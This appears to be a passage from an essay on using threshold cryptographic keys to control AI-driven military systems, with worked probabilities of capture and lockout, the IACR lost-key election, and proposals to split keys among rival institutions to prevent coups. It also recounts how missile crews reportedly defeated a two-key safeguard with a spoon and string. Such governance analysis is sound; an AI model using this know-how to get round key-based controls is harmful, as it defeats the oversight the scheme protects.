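A threshold key, which *n* people hold and any *k* of them can use, reduces the damage from losing any one person. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to make one. For a two-of-five key, the designer marks the secret as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a straight line through it with a random slope, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. A three-of-five key uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and in general a *k*-of-*n* key uses a curve of degree *k* − 1.

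If the holders combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder's device compute part of a signature from his share. The parts combine into a valid signature without the complete key ever existing in one place.

Suppose that plotters have a 0.1 chance of capturing each holder's share and that, separately, each share has a 0.1 chance of being lost or out of reach when the ruler needs it. If these events are independent, the results are:

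| Arrangement | Chance that plotters can use the key | Chance that the ruler's side cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Plotters can use the three-of-five key if they capture three, four or five shares, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.00856. The ruler's side is locked out if at least *n* − *k* + 1 shares are missing. This is also three, so the probability of a lockout is the same. Both failures are more than ten times less likely than with a single key. The other two divided keys each protect very well against one failure but make the other much more likely.

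Much of this benefit disappears if plotters can seize the holders together. Suppose they have a 0.05 chance of seizing all five at once, for example at a cabinet meeting. The chance of capture under the three-of-five key is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or 5.8 per cent. Requiring all five shares would reduce this only to 5.0 per cent, so the ruler would do better to keep the holders in different cities.

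The shares must also be kept where no holder can reach another's. To launch a missile, American crews had to turn two keys within seconds of each other. The keys were several metres apart so that neither of the two officers could launch alone. Bellovin writes that, from what he has read, the officers all worked out how to defeat this. One man could fasten a spoon to the far key, tie a string to the spoon, and pull the string while he turned the near key.

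### The cryptographers' lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a learned society for cryptographers, used a key of this kind in its own election. Three trustees each held a share of the key, and decrypting the result required all three shares. According to the explanation quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, this was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to learn how people had voted. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his share, so nobody could read the result.

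According to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election*, the association decided that two of the three key shares would be enough in future. If each share independently has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, this change reduces the chance of a lockout from 27 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If plotters have the same chance of capturing each share, the change also raises their chance of capturing enough shares from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

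The trustees were experts, and the loss was an ordinary human mistake. Other users of threshold keys will often know less. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that the human trustees of election systems rarely clearly understand their responsibilities. The association could rerun its election a week later with little harm, but a ruler whose police robots would not start during a riot might not get a second chance.

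### Holding the key or sharing it

A ruler who keeps the only key is the one person plotters need to capture. If he divides it among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it, he needs *k* shares to act, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block him by withholding theirs. If there are five shares, three are needed, and the ruler holds one, he needs two of the other four holders to act. Any three of those four can block him or use the key without him.

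The ruler can adjust the scheme in his own favour, but this raises the chance of either lockout or capture. Suppose every order needs his share and those of any two of four deputies. The deputies can then never act without him, and with the same 0.1 chances of capture and loss as before, plotters capture enough shares only 0.52 per cent of the time. But the chance of a lockout rises to 10.3 per cent, almost all of it from the loss of his own share. He could instead keep a complete key and let any three of five deputies act together if he dies. That lowers the chance of a lockout to 0.09 per cent but raises the chance of capture to 10.8 per cent. The deputies could also use their shares while he was alive, unless the machines could reliably detect his death.

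Treating each share as a separate risk also leaves out persuasion. Plotters here need to win over or deceive only three people, rather than the many officers needed for an ordinary coup. They might tell each holder that the other two have already agreed, a trick Davidson describes plotters playing on a room full of commanders. Cryptography makes this bluff harder, because a holder can ask to see the others' parts of the signature before adding his own, and nobody can forge them. Somebody still has to sign first, and his signature would prove his treason if either of the others took it to the ruler.

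Dividing the key among five people is compatible with the weak claim, but the strong claim fails whether or not the ruler divides it. If he does, he has to trust the holders. If he keeps the key himself, he has to trust the people who guard him, maintain his signing device and carry his messages. Gorbachev's guards, for example, answered to one of the men plotting against him.

### Keys held by rival institutions

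Divided keys could be useful to everyone else for the same reasons that an ambitious ruler would dislike them. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI systems should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require the approval of several high-ranking ones, perhaps with a veto for judges. A threshold key could enforce this. The president, the legislature, the supreme court, the military command and the regional governments might each hold a share, with any three able to authorise a large deployment inside the country. A president who wanted to clear protesters from a square would again need other people's help.

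Which institutions hold the key matters as much as how many do. If the Soviet Union had divided a three-of-five key among its president, vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and KGB chairman, the plotters of 1991 would have had four of the five shares, one more than they needed. The holders need different interests as well as different offices, and Yeltsin, whose authority came from the Russian republic, would have been a better choice than another minister. But rivals may also block orders that the country needs, for example by disagreeing about whether a riot is an insurrection until it is too late to stop it. Splitting a key therefore suits rare and grave decisions, such as changing the master keys or sending armed machines into the capital, better than daily patrols.

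One objection is that a strong leader will refuse to share the key, or will take it back later. French history gives this some support. De Gaulle answered the putsch of 1961 by taking full powers under the constitution's emergency article. The following year he proposed that the people elect the president directly, partly, Tertrais writes, because he believed he needed this legitimacy to have sole authority over nuclear weapons. Many citizens might likewise want their leader to take personal control of AI.

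Forethought replies that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove, because other powerful people would lose by their removal and could resist it together. Leaders also don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power, so each has a reason to accept limits that bind all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people reach them before AI progress accelerates sharply, while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead.

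A threshold key can strengthen such an agreement, because the machines can require three of the existing holders to approve any new set of keys. A president's soldiers may join him in ignoring a court's ruling, but the machines won't act if he is one signature short, however popular he is.

But he could arrest a judge and take her share, appoint friends to the offices that hold the others, or put pressure on the maintainers who can reset the lock. Dividing the keys is therefore likely to work longest where institutions already have independent power and can protect the people who hold the shares, and to be much weaker where one man appoints everybody. Even in a democracy, a president might leave the army's keys divided and buy a second force for himself. Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build such a personal guard. If the guard's machines accepted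 his signature alone, the other institutions would still have their shares of the army's keys but could no longer stop him.
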